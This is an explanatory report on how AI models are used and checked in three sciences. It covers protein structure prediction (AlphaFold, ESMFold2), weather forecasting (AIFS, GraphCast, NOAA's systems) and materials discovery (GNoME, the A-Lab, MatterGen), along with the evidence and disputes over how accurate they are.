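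Side chains were less accurate than the backbone. Among residues scoring 70 or more, 20% had a side chain in a clearly different position from the deposited model, and for 7% the map showed that the prediction was almost certainly wrong. When two crystal forms of the same protein were compared, the figures were 6% and 2%. The errors were just as common at the residues biologists care about most. Of 733 residues that the original experimenters had highlighted in their papers, 53 (also 7%) had predictions that were almost certainly wrong.

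Terwilliger and colleagues found that deposited models matched the experimental maps better than AlphaFold's predictions did, with average correlations of 0.86 and 0.56. Where the two disagreed, the deposited model usually fit the map better. Some researchers had suggested that AlphaFold might be more accurate, since experimenters sometimes have to guess where the map is blurred. In the later CASP assessment, Yuan and colleagues found that predictions agreed less well with experimental structures of poor quality, which leaves some room for this view. They suggest using such disagreements to find mistakes in the experiments.

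The sample of 102 was also favourable to AlphaFold, with 86% of residues having confidence scores above 90. Across all human proteins, only 36% of residues do, and 42% score below 70. Many of the low-scoring regions probably have no fixed shape.

Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and confirming important details by experiment. But the philosophy paper *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* observes that most scientists take AlphaFold's structures at face value. In drug discovery, for instance, researchers test the molecules they choose, but usually not the protein structures they started from. An error in the structure would then show up, if at all, as a molecule that doesn't work.

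### What laboratories have built on it

Crystallographers were among the first to benefit. An X-ray experiment records the strength of the scattered rays but not their phases, the relative timing of the waves, which are needed to compute a map of the protein's electron density. One way to supply the phases, called molecular replacement, is to take them from a model that closely resembles the unknown protein. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that AlphaFold's predictions have worked even where every model from the Protein Data Bank had failed. The two main crystallography software packages now import the predictions and convert their pLDDT confidence scores into the field's usual error estimates.

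In one of the 102 cases, a protein from a study of how corals make terpenes, Terwilliger and colleagues started with AlphaFold's prediction, removed the doubtful parts, and used the rest to recover phases from the X-ray data. They then improved the model and the map in turn. The prediction was accurate enough to produce a map that revealed an error in the prediction itself. Six consecutive residues were in the wrong place, although AlphaFold had given that region a confidence score above 90. The model deposited by the original experimenters, which was not used to make the map, fitted the map closely there.

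Designers of new proteins go from prediction to laboratory in a different way. In May 2026, Biohub, a research institute founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released a prediction model called ESMFold2. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that the model's developers used it to design antibodies and other proteins that should attach to targets involved in cancer and immune disease, including CTLA-4, a protein on immune cells. When the team made and tested the designs, a high proportion attached as predicted. These tests are good evidence that the designs bind, which a drug developer needs to know first, but they do not confirm the position of every atom.

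EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predictions, free for academic and commercial use. In September 2026 it added thousands of high-confidence pairs of viral proteins, from a survey of 2,812 sets of viral proteins across 23 families that matter to human health. Biohub's atlas has 1.1 billion structures, most of them for poorly studied proteins from soil, oceans and similar environments. These totals count predictions and give little indication of how many discoveries have followed. The computational biologist Christine Orengo told Callaway and Naddaf that the atlas would first need evaluating. Martin Steinegger, also a computational biologist, wondered how well ESMFold2 handles proteins very different from known ones, because the first ESMFold had not been especially good at them.

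### AlphaFold 3 and the systems that followed

Most proteins work by binding to something else. AlphaFold 3, which Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) presented in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. It replaces the Evoformer with a simpler module, the Pairformer, according to *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*. It also switches to diffusion to produce the coordinates, starting from a cloud of atoms and refining their positions step by step, as *Review of AlphaFold 3* explains.

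For proteins alone, AlphaFold 3 improved only modestly on AlphaFold 2. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found it slightly better at predicting complexes of several proteins, but the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated a very large number of candidates. At CASP16, the 2024 prediction contest, the best prediction for each single-domain target had the overall fold right, though most teams did much worse on a few hard targets. Complexes were much harder. Abriata and Dal Peraro report that half of the targets got only partially good predictions and that over 30% were highly difficult. Antibodies bound to their antigens were especially difficult.

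Newer systems target these weaknesses. ESMFold2's developers say it beats AlphaFold 3 on interacting proteins, including antibodies. It uses a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, according to Biohub (2026). Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's drug-discovery offshoot, announced in February 2026 that its system more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test with small molecules. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin placed first in several categories at CASP17 in late 2026. The team ran several prediction engines side by side and selected the best result.

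Choosing the best of several predicted structures remains difficult. Teams at CASP16 often generated a good structure but failed to rank it first. General-purpose AI agents have the same difficulty. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) reports that coding agents choose among their own attempts barely better than at random. The agents predict structures reasonably well if they can consult databases of sequences and structures, and much worse if they can't.

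### What stays unknown

Biologists still have no general principle that explains how a sequence determines a fold, despite AlphaFold's success. A lecturer can teach students how the network is built and how to read its scores, but cannot use it to explain why a given protein takes its shape. AlphaFold also predicts the final structure without showing how the protein folds into it.

Protein movement is another gap in what AlphaFold can predict. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, Randolph quotes John Moult, who co-founded CASP and said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction. Moult now lists several problems that nobody has fully solved, including how proteins switch between shapes as they work and how molecules bind to them. Abriata and Dal Peraro call predictions of how tightly a small molecule binds "totally unreliable", even when AlphaFold 3 places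 the molecule correctly.

The effects of mutations matter a great deal in medicine, and the models handle them poorly. A CASP16 target shows a related weakness. It was a fragment that experimenters had cut from a long viral protein, containing one whole domain and part of the next. In the experimental structure, the partial domain folds back and joins the whole one, but most teams predicted that it would stick out as a long helix. Yuan and colleagues suspect that cutting the chain changed its shape and that the models, which are known to be insensitive to such changes, missed the effect. A single mutation presumably raises the same difficulty, because the mutated sequence has almost the same relatives as the original, and those relatives dominate the network's input.

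### Who can run the model

Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 with its code. When AlphaFold 3 appeared in *Nature* in May 2024, outsiders could use it only through a website, and many scientists objected. CASP16 took place during this period, and because each account could submit only 20 jobs a day, some teams registered extra accounts. Users could not supply their own alignments, which had helped the best teams get more out of AlphaFold 2. They could also choose from only a limited set of small molecules, and the website's terms ruled out commercial use.

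In CASP's blind tests, assessors could measure AlphaFold 3's accuracy from its predictions alone. But without the code, other researchers could not look for the causes of its errors, retrain it or adapt it to a new problem. The company later released the code and the trained parameters, and users who install them can supply their own alignments and any small molecule. By then, outside groups had also produced similar models.

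Isomorphic Labs has kept its newer system proprietary, so outsiders can test it blind only if the company takes part. ESMFold2, by contrast, is fully open source. This difference affects whether scientists can keep using and building on a system after its developer loses interest. By August 2026, Google DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team, and some members had left or moved to Isomorphic Labs. Randolph found that scientists were largely unworried, because the database and website were still running and researchers elsewhere had already reproduced and extended much of the work.

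## Weather forecasting: public agencies that run models they cannot explain

Weather agencies in Europe and the United States use learned models every day, although nobody can explain how such a model arrives at a particular forecast. They adopted these models partly because forecasters learn within days whether a forecast was right. Biologists, by contrast, need an experiment to check an AlphaFold prediction, and they often don't run one.

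### Two ways to compute a forecast

A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, including the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at each point of a global grid. A supercomputer then solves equations for how air moves and exchanges heat and moisture, advancing the state in small time steps. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, runs a model of this kind, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), with grid points 9 km apart.

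Learned models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) are neural networks that do not solve these equations. Both learned mainly from ERA5, a reanalysis of past weather. ECMWF produces a reanalysis by running a physics model through past decades and repeatedly correcting it with observations from the time. This gives a complete record, even for places where nobody was measuring. Learned models therefore get some physics indirectly, through data that a physics model helped to produce.

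Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS Single 1.1.0*, describe how AIFS steps a forecast forward. The network takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and produces the state six hours from now:

*x(t + 6 h) = M(x(t), x(t − 6 h))*.

Here *x* stands for the weather values at all grid points and *M* for the trained network. The program feeds each new state back in as the current one. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

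ECMWF first trained the network to predict single steps in ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022. It then trained it on chains of steps up to three days long, so that it learned to work from its own slightly wrong predictions. Training minimised the squared error. If a forecast puts a storm 100 km from where it occurs, the error counts twice, once where the storm should not be and once where it should. A blurred forecast can therefore score better than a sharp one that is slightly misplaced, so the network learns to smooth out extremes.

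### Scoring every forecast

Weather services compare forecasts with station readings, weather balloons and the analysis, their best estimate of the atmosphere's state at the time in question. Many services also issue ensembles, sets of slightly different forecasts that show how uncertain the outlook is. A common measure for ensembles is the continuous ranked probability score:

*CRPS = average of |xᵢ − y| − ½ × average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|*,

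where each *xᵢ* or *xⱼ* is the prediction of one member of the ensemble and *y* is what happened. Lower is better. The first term measures how far the members were from the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, so that an ensemble does not get a better score just by hiding its uncertainty.

ECMWF publishes scorecards that compare AIFS with IFS, and runs GraphCast and models from Huawei, Microsoft and NVIDIA every day for comparison. *TIGGE at 20* (Snell, 2026) describes a shared archive that gives researchers 20 years of ensemble forecasts from weather centres around the world. A new model can therefore build a long track record quickly, and outsiders can check it. In biology, by contrast, users mostly have to rely on AlphaFold's own confidence scores.

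A weakness of this scoring is that the analysis comes partly from a physics model. *AIFS* (2024) reports that an early version of the learned model seemed worse than IFS at about 16 km altitude when ECMWF compared both with analyses, but not necessarily when it compared them with balloon measurements.

### How ECMWF put AIFS into service

The version history in ECMWF's *AIFS ENS* begins on 13 October 2023 with an experimental model on a coarse 111 km grid. ECMWF ran AIFS four times a day and published the forecasts. It introduced a finer grid in January 2024 and added rainfall in February. On 25 February 2025, after sixteen months of trials, it made AIFS operational. ECMWF (2025) says that it refined the model with its member states and users, and that operational status means the model is openly available and supported around the clock. In the announcement, ECMWF bases its case for the model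 on accuracy, speed and usefulness, and does not mention any requirement to explain how the network reaches a forecast.

At the launch, ECMWF reported that AIFS beat physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. AIFS also used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. An earlier preprint of *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan et al., 2025) reports that AIFS gains about one day over IFS in forecasting sunlight reaching the ground and wind at 100 metres (which matters for wind turbines), so a five-day AIFS forecast of these is about as good as a four-day IFS forecast. The operational model improved on the last experimental version by 4 to 6% overall and by up to 12% for precipitation.

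ECMWF (2025) added a learned ensemble of 51 forecasts on 1 July, again with gains of up to 20% over the physics-based ensemble. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) found the learned ensemble better for most variables, but sometimes worse above about 16 km.

The experimental versions also sometimes forecast impossible weather, such as negative rainfall or more rain from convection (rising warm air) than rain in total. Moldovan and colleagues added a final layer to the network that rules out such values, which also reduced its tendency to forecast too much drizzle.

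The first operational version had another fault. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* reports that the model kept forecasting rain under clear skies in certain places, including one in the English Fens and one in southern Mongolia. The amount was usually a millimetre or two a day but could reach 25. In a physics model, a programmer might look for a mistake in the equations for rain, but AIFS has no such equations. ECMWF traced the fault to the model's training, which had put too much emphasis on soil moisture and created a false link between soil moisture and rain. Its staff cut that emphasis by a factor of 100 and trained a new version, which no longer forecast the false rain and was otherwise about as accurate as before. They did not need to understand the rest of the network to repair the fault. ECMWF's public list of known issues still includes occasional rain without cloud,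 faint rain over the Sahara and winds that are too weak around cyclones.

### Why the physics models still run

AIFS cannot start a forecast without IFS, the physics-based system. Both models begin from the same initial state, which ECMWF calculates by combining a short physics-based forecast with about 60 million observations. IFS also has a finer grid, which helps it forecast small areas of intense weather. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a trial system that forecasts directly from observations, but in 2026 ECMWF was still improving both its physics-based and AI models. AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF's key forecasting systems IFS and AIFS* reports that the two were upgraded together.

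The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put three new systems into service in December 2025 and kept its physics models. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the first as a Google DeepMind model that NOAA adapted. TechSpot reports that a 16-day forecast takes about 40 minutes and 0.3% of the computing that the physics-based equivalent needs, not counting training.

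The second system is an ensemble of 31 forecasts. According to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026), it stays accurate for 18 to 24 hours longer than the physics-based ensemble. The third system pools the two ensembles. It consistently beat both in initial tests, presumably because learned and physics-based models make different mistakes. If so, an agency has reason to keep its physics model even when a learned one scores higher.

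Hurricane forecasters have seen some of the largest gains. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) presents WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model whose five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 230 km for storms in 2023 and 2024, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In September, Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that Google DeepMind's track forecasts had so far that year been more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones, using figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre and a co-author of the Google DeepMind paper. Other AI models are not necessarily as accurate, as Lowry (2026) stressed in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, after Hurricane Isaias in October.

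### Training a model without strong cyclones

A good average score can hide failures on rare events, because nearly all the weather in the average is ordinary. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by controlling what a model saw in training. They used NVIDIA's FourCastNet, which is relatively cheap to train, and prepared five sets of ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015:

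- The full set contained everything.
- The set without strong cyclones left out every moment when sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). The lower the pressure, the stronger the storm, so this removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, and a quarter of the data.
- The random set was equally small but kept the strong cyclones.
- Two further sets left out strong cyclones only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic.

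They trained five networks on each set, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. Category 5 here meant a pressure below 970 hPa in ERA5, which shows cyclones as weaker than they were.

Networks trained on the full or random set forecast the storms' growth fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. Networks trained without strong cyclones forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023, but every forecast from these networks showed the storm weakening at first. They also predicted weakening when they started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data. Yet they did about as well as the others on storm tracks, weaker cyclones and global weather, so the usual scores did not reveal the problem.

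Leaving out strong cyclones from only one ocean did much less harm. Networks trained without the strong western Pacific storms still had some skill there, and on three of 13 storms they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. All the training sets also contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these form differently and did not help. FourCastNet apparently needs examples of the same kind of storm at a similar strength, but not necessarily from the same ocean.

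Some of the same researchers then studied a real case, the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024, in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026). The storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 km wide. GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, although the most in their training data for that area was 33 mm.

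The training data included similar storms elsewhere with as much rain or more. To find out whether GraphCast relied on them, the researchers trained it further on data that capped rain from such storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, although it still predicted the wind and pressure pattern correctly. This supports the idea that GraphCast learns from similar storms in other regions. However, the extra training also taught it a false upper limit, so the test doesn't show exactly what it would have predicted if it had never seen heavier rain.

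### Later evidence on extremes

Studies have reached different conclusions about how well existing AI models predict extremes. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that physics-based models predicted record heat, cold and wind better than AI models did. Those tests used single forecasts. A network trained to minimise squared error tends towards the average of the possible outcomes, so its single forecast will usually understate a record. An ensemble of forecasts can include the record as one possibility.

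*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) found that learned ensembles missed far fewer heat records than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) also favours learned models in most settings. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that one of Google DeepMind's models forecast cyclone positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but underestimated peak winds.

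None of these studies removed anything from the training data, so they do not overturn the result for FourCastNet. A local heat record may well resemble hot days elsewhere in the training data. The nearest thing to a counterexample is *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026). Its model, StormGen, was trained without 96 of the most extreme rainstorms, including Hurricane Harvey, and still generated storms in the range missing from its training data. But StormGen produces possible rainstorms for risk studies, not forecasts, and it was given the early rainfall of each missing storm and an instruction to make the storm extreme. It is still unknown whether newer forecasting models would pass the test that FourCastNet failed.

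### What forecasters can learn from the models

Forecasters can read a learned model's weather maps as they would any others. For the rain in Dubai, they could point to a low-pressure system over the Persian Gulf that drew moist air northwards. This textbook account explains the rain but not why the network predicted it.

ECMWF's developers see signs that AIFS has learned some physics. *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0*, by Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan, cites the model's accurate forecast, four days ahead, of a snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025. Such a storm happens there roughly once a century, and the training data held no clear match. Given the Dubai study, another explanation is that AIFS had learned from similar snowstorms elsewhere. That would still be more than memorising local weather, but it would give less reason than learned physics to trust the model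 with a storm stronger than any on record.

Researchers can also test a model against known physical relations. In a tropical cyclone above the lowest layer of air, the inward push of the pressure difference roughly balances two outward effects of the wind's motion:

*g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV*.

Here *g* is gravity, *Z* is the height at which the air has a given pressure, *r* is the distance from the storm's centre, *V* is the speed of the wind around it, and *f* reflects the Earth's rotation. Cyclones in ERA5 satisfy this balance. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's cyclones violated it within about 200 km of the centre, even when the network had trained on strong cyclones and forecast them fairly well. The network could therefore make useful forecasts that did not satisfy a basic relation in its training data.

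Newer models pass an easier test. Chalumeau and colleagues checked whether lower pressure goes with stronger wind across many forecast storms. The rank correlation between pressure and wind was −0.83 and −0.84 in two Google DeepMind models, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses. This test is easier because a model can pass it and still give the wrong wind speed for a particular pressure.

Learned models can also suggest new questions about the atmosphere. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used a weather model that can calculate how each starting value affects the outcome. It searched for small changes to those values that would have turned Hurricane Fiona of 2022 towards the US East Coast, as Sandy turned in 2012, and found a storm with a central pressure more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Physicists would still have to check that the real atmosphere could produce such a storm.

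WeatherNext Cyclones predicted how strong cyclones would become better than a specialised high-resolution US model did, despite using much coarser data. Forecasters had thought that such predictions required very detailed simulations. Alet and colleagues conclude that coarse data contain more information about a storm's strength than people had recognised. Meteorologists now have reason to look for that information, but they have not yet identified it.

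## Materials discovery: many candidates and few confirmed materials

Checking a model's proposal for a new crystal takes longer than checking a weather forecast, because chemists have to make the crystal, which can take weeks and often fails. AI models have proposed hundreds of thousands of crystals since 2023, but chemists have made only a small number of them, and some of those turned out to be known already. The opacity of the neural networks matters less here than in chess or biology, because researchers recheck the networks' choices with a conventional physics calculation, and most of the difficulties arise after that step.

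### How a calculation decides that a crystal is stable

Researchers calculate a crystal's energy with density functional theory (DFT), which approximates how its electrons behave. They then compare that energy with the energy of every other combination of compounds the same atoms could form. If any combination has a lower energy, the crystal tends to break up into those compounds.

Barium titanate, BaTiO₃, makes a good example. Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, calculate that barium oxide (BaO) and titanium dioxide (TiO₂) release 262 meV per atom when they combine to form it. (A meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, a unit of energy on the scale of atoms.) With the two oxides set at zero, BaTiO₃ therefore lies at −262. Now take a second candidate, Ba₂TiO₄. Its seven atoms could instead form one unit of BaO, with two atoms, and one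 of BaTiO₃, with five. The average energy of that mixture is

*(2 × 0 + 5 × (−262)) / 7 = −187 meV per atom*.

The energy of Ba₂TiO₄ must be below −187 meV per atom for it to be stable against this mixture. According to Pires and colleagues, BaO and BaTiO₃ release a further 98 meV per atom when they react to form Ba₂TiO₄. That puts its energy at about −285 meV per atom, so it is stable against the mixture.

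Ba₂TiO₄ now competes with BaTiO₃. One unit of Ba₂TiO₄ and one of TiO₂ contain the same atoms as two units of BaTiO₃, and their average energy is about −200. The energy of BaTiO₃ is still lower, but the margin has shrunk from 262 to 62.

On a graph of calculated energy against composition, the compounds predicted to be stable lie on the convex hull, the line a string would form if someone pulled it tight against the points from below. The hull depends on which competing compounds people have included, so adding a new stable compound can leave older ones above the line, where they no longer count as stable.

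### Why a stable compound may be impossible to make

DFT energies typically have errors of tens of meV per atom. Pires and colleagues note that this is about as large as the margin by which most compounds count as stable. The errors can be larger. For example, DFT places LaMnO₃, which chemists have made many times, 120 meV per atom above the hull.

The calculation also describes a crystal at absolute zero, while chemists make most of these compounds in furnaces. In the calculated crystal, every site holds one particular element, but high temperatures often cause two similar elements to share sites at random. The predicted compound then doesn't form, and the disordered one that does may be an alloy chemists have known for decades. This problem causes most of the disputes over AI-proposed materials.

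Even when the calculation is right, the starting powders may form a different compound and then stop reacting. A compound that chemists can make may still have no useful property, or contain an element too rare or radioactive to use.

### GNoME's 2.2 million structures

Google DeepMind announced GNoME, its system for finding new crystals, in November 2023. Merchant and Cubuk (2023) presented 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable, in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*. The technical paper, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023), explains how the system found them.

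GNoME's neural network predicts a crystal's energy from its atoms and the links between them. The researchers first trained it on about 69,000 crystals from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated compounds. Over the whole project, a program generated more than a billion candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. In each round, the network picked the candidates that looked stable, and the researchers calculated their energies with DFT and added the results to the training data. Fewer than 6% of the picks were stable in the DFT calculations at the start, but more than 80% were after six rounds.

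The 2.2 million structures lay below the hull of the earlier databases, but many of them competed with one another. When the researchers redrew the hull to include them, 381,000 of the new crystals were on it. GNoME's structures also displaced at least 5,000 older compounds from the hull, and Merchant and colleagues expect later discoveries to displace some of the 381,000.

The 80% figure measures agreement with DFT, not success in a laboratory. For laboratory evidence, Merchant and colleagues compared GNoME's structures with those of crystals experimenters had made since March 2021, the date of the databases GNoME started from, and found 736 matches. This test resembles the blind contests in protein prediction and is good evidence that the method finds real compounds. It doesn't give a success rate for the other 380,000, most of which nobody had tried to make. Experimenters also found these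 736 compounds without GNoME's help.

### Objections from two chemists

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the list as experimental chemists and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once credible, novel and useful.

Cheetham and Seshadri's main objection is that GNoME lists ordered structures for materials that would probably be disordered, with different elements sharing the same sites. One entry, TbSmSeO₂, has terbium and samarium on separate sites, although the two elements have the same charge here and are almost the same size. In a real sample they would almost certainly mix, and the result would be a variant of a structure that chemists already know. False ordering makes a crystal less symmetrical, so Cheetham and Seshadri could look for signs of it across the whole list. The four most common symmetry types in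 GNoME's list cover about 34% of it, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. Among the 24 most common types in the main database of experimental structures, only one lacks such a centre, and it accounts for 1% of the structures.

To judge novelty, they drew ten entries at random and found a known structure that corresponded to each. Ten is a small sample, and they expected the full list to contain some strikingly new compounds. They also questioned the entries' usefulness, since about 11% contain radioactive elements such as actinium, and a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. They added that chemists normally call a compound a material only once it has shown some use, so in their view GNoME had produced a list of proposed compounds and no materials. They still considered the approach sound, because the chemical compositions it suggested were believable.

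Merchant and Cubuk later addressed the point about disorder indirectly in the A-Lab paper, which they co-wrote. The corrected version explains that all such databases list ordered structures because the calculations cannot place a fraction of an atom on a site. Chemists still have to work out which entries would be disordered when made.

### The A-Lab and its correction

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes its attempts to make compounds that the Materials Project had calculated to be thermodynamically stable or very nearly so. The compounds were first cross-checked against Google DeepMind's data.

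For each target, a model trained on published recipes suggests up to five sets of starting powders, and a second model suggests a temperature. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them for four hours, grind the product and measure how it scatters X-rays. Each crystal scatters X-rays in its own pattern of peaks, so two more models can estimate which compounds the sample contains and how much of each. If the target makes up less than half of the sample, another program chooses a new recipe based on the reactions observed in the lab so far.

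This last step worked well for CaFe₂P₂O₉. The first recipes produced two intermediate compounds that would release only 8 meV per atom in forming the target, so the reaction stalled. The program found a route through a different intermediate that would release 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

The paper originally reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the X-ray data and concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the ordered compounds the lab was trying to make. Most of the rest had already appeared in the literature, and they found no new materials.

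*Nature* issued a correction in early 2026, more than two years after publishing the paper. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (*Author Correction*) write that by "new" they had meant new to the lab's prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". Their manual reanalysis of the X-ray patterns, which reviewers checked, confirmed 36 successes and left four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The paper's title, originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, now ends in "inorganic materials".

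In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues give up the claim of novelty but maintain that the robots made the intended compounds. Even this narrower claim depends on a generous definition of success, since they count a partly disordered version of a target. The lab can still be useful to chemists who want a recipe for a compound and don't mind whether it is new.

Only 30% of the lab's 353 recipes produced their target, and compounds calculated to be more stable were not clearly easier to make. Of the 17 targets the lab never made, 11 had reactions that were too slow. When the researchers reground some of those samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed.

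### MatterGen's test compound

Microsoft's MatterGen proposes crystals with properties the user specifies. According to *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026), it starts from a random arrangement of atoms and adjusts their positions and the shape of the repeating unit step by step until it has a plausible crystal that meets the request. Zeni and colleagues, who developed MatterGen, published it in *Nature* in January 2025. To test it, they chose TaCr₂O₆, one of its proposals for a crystal that is hard to compress. The Decoder reports that they made the compound with the Shenzhen Institute of Advanced Technology.

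They reported that the sample was a disordered version of the prediction, with tantalum on a third of the shared sites and chromium on the rest. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the sample was essentially a compound first described in 1971, which contains equal amounts of the two metals. That compound was in MatterGen's training data. The published descriptions of the two structures look different, but they match when one is rotated by 90 degrees.

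Juelsholt also found a mistake in the X-ray analysis. Researchers work out a composition by adjusting a model of the crystal until its calculated X-ray pattern fits the measured one. In Zeni and colleagues' fit, the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible, and the amount of vibration assumed affects the calculated composition. With realistic vibration, Juelsholt got 43% tantalum, closer to the known compound's 50% than to the predicted 33%. The reanalysis also found that an impurity made up about 10% of the sample by weight, compared with 2% in the original analysis. Juelsholt warns that even these figures are uncertain, because the developers did not describe their instrument in enough detail.

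Nobody had reported the exact composition that MatterGen predicted, but it is new only in that limited sense, because tantalum and chromium can mix in a continuous range of proportions in this structure and anyone could list endless unreported compositions. A new proportion would be useful if it improved a property. This one did not, as the sample's resistance to compression was 169 gigapascals, lower than the known compound's 181.

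Juelsholt did not contact the developers before publishing, so the paper does not include their response. The developers had already acknowledged the general problem in an early preprint, *MatterGen* (2023), which notes that one of the model's proposals, Re₃Ir, could be an ordered approximation of a known alloy. They also published the X-ray data that Juelsholt needed to find the error. Apart from some iron oxides that the developers had already flagged, Juelsholt could not match any other published MatterGen proposal to an earlier report.

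### What chemists had made by late 2026

The most careful recent test is *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried to make 34 predicted three-element compounds from three large databases, including the Materials Project, by melting the ingredients together with an electric arc. They counted a prediction as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

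| What formed | Targets |
|---|---|
| A predicted stable structure | 6 |
| A different ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered solid | 1 |
| A mixture of other compounds | 11 |
| Nothing they could identify | 4 |

Three of the 34 were new by this standard: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. The team also found the first known structure of YCoSi₃, whose formula had appeared in a 1974 paper. The databases contain many conventional calculations as well as AI-generated candidates, so this tests predicted stability in general, not any one AI model.

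Di Gianluca and colleagues also review earlier tests, whose results vary widely. Gautier and colleagues made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all from one family that chemists understand well. Narayan and colleagues made none of 15. Prein and colleagues made seven of 16, but say six of the seven were already known.

Better filters might help. Eleven of the 34 targets met three conditions: a model gave them a low probability of disorder, one of the databases placed them below the hull, and in a simulation, small vibrations did not pull the structure apart. Eight of these 11, and none of the other 23, formed an ordered compound with the right composition, though three of the eight were already known. The researchers found and measured this pattern in the same results, so it still needs to be tested on new compounds. If it holds, chemists could apply it without new DFT calculations.

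No compound in these studies went from an AI proposal through outside confirmation to a working device. Di Gianluca and colleagues established the structures of their three compounds but did not show what they might be good for. Some of the 736 crystals that match GNoME's list may be useful, but chemists made them independently of GNoME. Companies may have got further without publishing.

AI has an easier task when the goal is a property that a machine can measure immediately. StatNano's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* describes PoLARIS, an AI-guided laboratory that searches for better ways to make tiny light-emitting plates. Such a lab can measure the brightness of each batch and adjust the next one without first determining whether the compound is new.

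### Why the field lacks a quick, agreed check

Pires and colleagues write that their field has no "proof assistant", the software that can check every step of a mathematical proof. They connected an AI agent, a version of Claude, to a database of 193,416 compounds calculated to be stable, and asked it for a new solar-cell material. The agent searched the database and the literature and settled on Sr₂ZnP₂ in four minutes and 20 seconds. To find out whether the material works, someone would have to make it and build a cell.

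The calculations cannot establish in advance which compounds are stable. Most compounds lie close to the hull, so even a small error can move one from unstable to stable. Matbench Discovery, which presents a benchmark for models that predict stability, warns that accurate models can therefore still produce many false positives. The databases also disagree. Of the 31 targets in the arc-melting study that appeared in more than one database, 14 were stable in one and unstable in another.

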